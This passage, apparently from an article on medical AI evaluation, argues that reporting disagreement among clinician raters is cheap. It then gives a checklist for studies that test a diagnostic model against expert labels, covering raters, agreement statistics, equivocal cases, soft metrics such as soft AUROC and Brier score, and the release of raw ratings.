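Reporting label uncertainty needn't take much extra work. Most research groups with a panel have already collected the separate ratings, and calculating a soft AUROC takes almost no computing time once the cases are sorted. Publishing the ratings takes more care because, as Lionetti and colleagues point out, it can raise privacy, ethical or legal problems. They also see a possible benefit for fairness, because other researchers could check whether experts disagree more about some groups of patients than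 others.

### A reporting list

A study that tests a diagnostic model against clinicians' labels should report the following:

- **Raters.** Give the number of raters, their specialty and training, how many read each case, and how the researchers assigned cases to them.
- **Evidence.** List what the raters could see, including any later test results, and whether the model had the same information.
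- **Agreement.** Report kappa or a similar measure, together with the raw percentage of agreement and the share of positive cases. If the raters used a graded scale, calculate agreement before reducing the ratings to yes or no as well as afterwards.
- **Aggregation rule.** State exactly how several ratings became one label, including what happened to ties.
- **Equivocal cases.** Define "equivocal" before testing the model, and report how many cases met the definition.
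- **Results with and without equivocal cases.** Give the result for all cases first, then the results for clear and equivocal cases separately.
- **Soft metrics.** Report at least one soft ranking metric with its ceiling, and one score that measures the probabilities themselves, such as the Brier score. Say whether the soft labels are vote shares, rescaled ratings or estimates from a hidden-truth model.
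- **Raw ratings.** Release every rating for every test case, with a code in place of each rater's name. If privacy rules prevent this, publish the number of raters who chose each answer for each case.
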